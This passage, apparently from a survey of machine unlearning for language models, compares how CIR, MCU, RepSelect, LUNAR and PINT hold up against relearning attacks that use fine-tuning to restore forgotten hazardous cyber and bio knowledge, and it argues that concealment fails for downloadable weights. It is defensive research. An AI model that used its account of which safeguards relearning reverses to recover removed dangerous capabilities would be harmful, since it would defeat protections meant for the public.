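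Their main evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same relearning procedure. Relearning usually reversed forgetting that occurred after the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%, while earlier forgetting generally survived. This fits the idea that the reversible part of forgetting is damage to shared concepts. But the researchers found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the largest value that fitted the pattern, so it needs confirmation on new models and data.

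On Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy reduction that remained after relearning was over 30 times as large with CIR as with the best baseline, Circuit Breakers, which makes residual-stream activations perpendicular to their original values. The ratio is large mostly because little of the baseline's effect survived. Accuracy on such questions can fall only about 40 points before reaching chance, so the baseline's lasting reduction was little more than one point at most.

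### Dominant and minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, applies the relearning test to RMU with and without CIR. It also adds a second remedy, based on a measurement of where unlearning and relearning act.

The first few principal components of a model's representations, the *dominant* ones, account for most of the variance. The many others are *minor*. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there but much less in the minor ones. A simplified theory gives the share that relearning reverses along component $k$ as

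$$1-e^{-b\,\sigma_k^2\,n}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $n$ is the number of relearning steps and $b$ is a positive constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. When relearning has undone 95% of the change along the first, it has undone only 3% along the second.

*Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU) therefore removes the mean direction and the top components from a representation before computing the loss. If $P$ is the matrix that does this, RMU's forget term becomes $\lVert Ph-cu\rVert^2$. When the removed directions are perpendicular to each other, the gradient with respect to $h$ is $2(Ph-cPu)$, which has no part along any of them. (The paper's gradient omits the $P$ in front of $u$, but the correct gradient supports its argument better.) MCU changes the loss and CIR filters the weight update afterwards, so a developer can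 use both.

All results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 65.1% on MMLU before unlearning. The last two columns give accuracy on the forgotten questions.

| Forget set (original accuracy) | Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber (57.6) | RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| | RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| | RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| | RMU + both | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
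| | MLP breaking + both | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| WMDP-Bio (64.0) | RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| | RMU + both | 63.5 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| | MLP breaking + both | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years (68.4) | RMU | 56.8 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| | RMU + CIR | 57.1 | 30.7 | 37.4 |
| | RMU + both | 57.2 | 31.7 | 33.7 |
| | MLP breaking + both | 63.8 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

Ordinary RMU looked successful until relearning restored nearly all the lost accuracy on WMDP-Cyber and the Years set. RMU also lowered MMLU scores far more than in Li and colleagues' experiments, probably because the retain texts came from the same fields as the forget sets.

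The two remedies together nearly stopped recovery on the Years set, where accuracy was 33.7% after relearning, but MMLU was still about eight points below the original. On WMDP-Cyber, they preserved MMLU, but relearning raised accuracy to 43.3%, recovering more than half of the original model's advantage over guessing. MLP breaking with both remedies did better on all three sets. RMU's distant random target may be part of the problem, since reaching it takes a larger change than making an output perpendicular to its old value.

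To check that the choice of directions matters, the researchers replaced the top components in MCU with the same number of random directions. With MLP breaking and CIR, this raised accuracy after relearning from 31.6% to 37.6% on WMDP-Cyber and from 26.4% to 29.7% on WMDP-Bio. These differences modestly support the theory, but gaps of a few points may be noise because the WMDP sets, which follow Sondej and Yang's selection, have only 203 cybersecurity and 144 biosecurity questions.

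The theory also explains slow recovery better than it explains removal. Under its formula, 100 times as many relearning steps would also undo 95% of the change in the minor component. The researchers argue that this wouldn't happen in practice, because the gradients along minor components differ between examples and average out. A low score after a fixed amount of relearning can't show whether the knowledge is gone or would just take longer to recover.

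### RepSelect

In June 2026, Sondej and colleagues introduced RepSelect, which develops CIR further. It finds the common directions from the weight gradients, so it doesn't have to track activations separately, and it shrinks those directions instead of deleting them:

$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

Here $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the top directions, $\lambda_i$ measures how prominent each one is, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of these values. If three directions have values of 10, 2 and 1, RepSelect keeps a tenth of the activation along the first, half along the second and all of it along the third. It treats the output gradients the same way. One pass through the data and a single weight update are enough.

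Sondej and colleagues compared where unlearning and relearning change a model's weights. Within the directions they analysed, 34% of the relearning update fell in the 50 most prominent forget-set directions, compared with 33% to 41% for the baseline unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. The baseline methods and relearning therefore change largely the same part of the model, which would explain why relearning so easily reverses them.

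One study compared RepSelect with RMU, NPO and three other methods on three models and five datasets, with the same limit on side effects. After relearning, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best baseline in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of correct biosecurity answers was 0.017 after unlearning and rose only to 0.033 after relearning. In a separate prompt-based test on biosecurity questions, RepSelect scored 0.001, RMU 0.294 and the original model 0.517.

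RepSelect's effect was less durable on replies that encourage animal abuse. On the same model, relearning raised the probability of harmful replies from 0.128 to 0.178. Sondej and colleagues report a lasting reduction of 13% per token on this dataset. They note that the reduction compounds, so a 50-token answer keeps only about 0.1% of its original probability. However, that calculation applies to one exact wording, and a harmful reply can be worded in many ways.

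### LUNAR's robustness scores

*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* reports several robustness tests on PISTOL of a LUNAR version that edits more than one layer (three in Llama2-7B). Two tests interfere with the edited layers, one stores the weights at lower precision, and one rephrases the questions. The scores are ROUGE-1 on the forget set, where lower means the model reproduced less of it.

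| Test | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.183 |
| Layer skip | 0.117 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.115 | 0.100 |
| Reversal | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.167 | 0.123 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Rephrased questions | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

All these scores are low, but none comes from a relearning test. They are also lower than the 0.341 that a Llama2-7B model retrained without the contract scored by guessing. After the layer-skip test, many replies were garbled, and one model gave an interest rate of "22222222%". A score near zero can therefore mean that the test broke the model's output, so it is weak evidence about whether the contract is still in the weights.

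The same paper measures how readily a model produces the stored text. Lower scores on the forget set are better. On PISTOL, LUNAR scored 0.25, compared with 0.52 to 0.77 for five output-based methods. On TOFU, it had no clear advantage, scoring 0.04 compared with 0.02 to 0.05 for the other methods.

LUNAR is unlikely to fully remove information about a contract, because it doesn't change whatever the unedited layers store. An independent test of LUNAR in 2026 recovered much of the forgotten material.

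### PINT: forgetting as independence

Shkabrii and colleagues proposed another definition of forgetting in November 2026. A model can recite a text only if its representation of the words so far carries information about the next word. Their method, PINT, trains the final-layer representation to be statistically independent of the next token on the forget set. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC):

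$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{m^2}\,\text{Tr}(KHLH)$$

For $m$ token positions, $K$ contains the similarity between each pair of representations, $L$ has a 1 where two positions share the same next token and a 0 elsewhere, and $H$ subtracts averages. With suitable similarity measures, the underlying quantity is zero exactly when representation and next token are independent. A second term keeps retain-set representations close to the frozen model's.

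Suppose the forget set has four positions, two followed by "florist" and two by "doctor", and the model uses two representations, A and B, whose similarity is 0.2. If A always comes before "florist" and B before "doctor", the HSIC is $(1-0.2)/4=0.2$. If A and B each come once before each word, the HSIC is zero, because the difference between A and B, though unchanged, no longer helps to predict the occupation.

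RMU would remove the dependence by sending A and B to the same point. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that PINT's forget loss must be small whenever RMU's is, but the reverse doesn't hold. Sending distinct inputs to one point is therefore enough for independence, but it also destroys differences that the model may need for other questions.

The researchers tested this on 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university major. The model had to forget the occupations of 256 people and keep their majors. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on the occupations close to chance, but RMU reduced accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT reduced it only to 97%. RMU did no better with the other layers and settings they tried. PINT also worked on Llama 3 70B, where it reduced WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 53.0% to 27.6% and MMLU accuracy only from 75.2% to 75.0%.

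Shkabrii and colleagues connect independence to memorisation with a bound. Let EM be the share of forget-set tokens that the model predicts correctly, and $\text{EM}_\perp$ the share it would get right if its predictions were unrelated to the text. Then

$$\text{EM}-\text{EM}_\perp\le C\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$$

where $C$ depends on how sharply the model's predictions change between nearby representations. $C$ could grow as HSIC falls and cancel the benefit, though this didn't happen in their experiments.

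Independence in this sense is weaker than removal as Deeb and Roger define it. PINT's condition applies to the vectors the model computes with its current weights, and a late layer could satisfy it by scrambling an answer that earlier layers still supply. Probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT's hidden states than from those of the other methods, but RMU's results show that probes can fail on a model that can still relearn the information. In a test that comes closer to examining the weights, researchers add random noise to some training examples and later check whether the model's gradients still correlate with that noise. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, compared with at most 63% for the other methods.

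### When concealment is enough

Safety may not require removing information. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making it hard enough to reach could suffice, and LUNAR's developers consider editing one layer adequate when users can't access the weights. Concealment may be enough when people can use a model only through a company's service, because they can't fine-tune it unless the company lets them. The company can also watch for suspicious requests and replace the model when someone finds a weakness.

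Even then, suppression has limits. Deeb and Roger warn that developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists adversarial prompts, because nobody can test every prompt. Au and colleagues found in September 2026 that unlearned models can reveal through their replies what their developers wanted them to forget. Sondej and colleagues argue that suppression is no longer enough if the service offers fine-tuning.

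The argument fails for downloadable weights. The developer can't monitor or recall private copies, and a defence has to withstand every later method as well as those available on the day of release. Dang, Pham and colleagues expect RMU to produce weak gradients, which may hinder a search for adversarial prompts but don't stop someone from training the model further. One person who restores the knowledge can share the restored model with everyone else.

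For such models, Roger suggests keeping the information out of the pretraining data. It then doesn't have to be removed later, but the filter has to catch enough that a large model can't infer the rest, without taking out too much useful material on related subjects. The filter also has to work in the first full training run, because experiments on smaller models are only partly informative.
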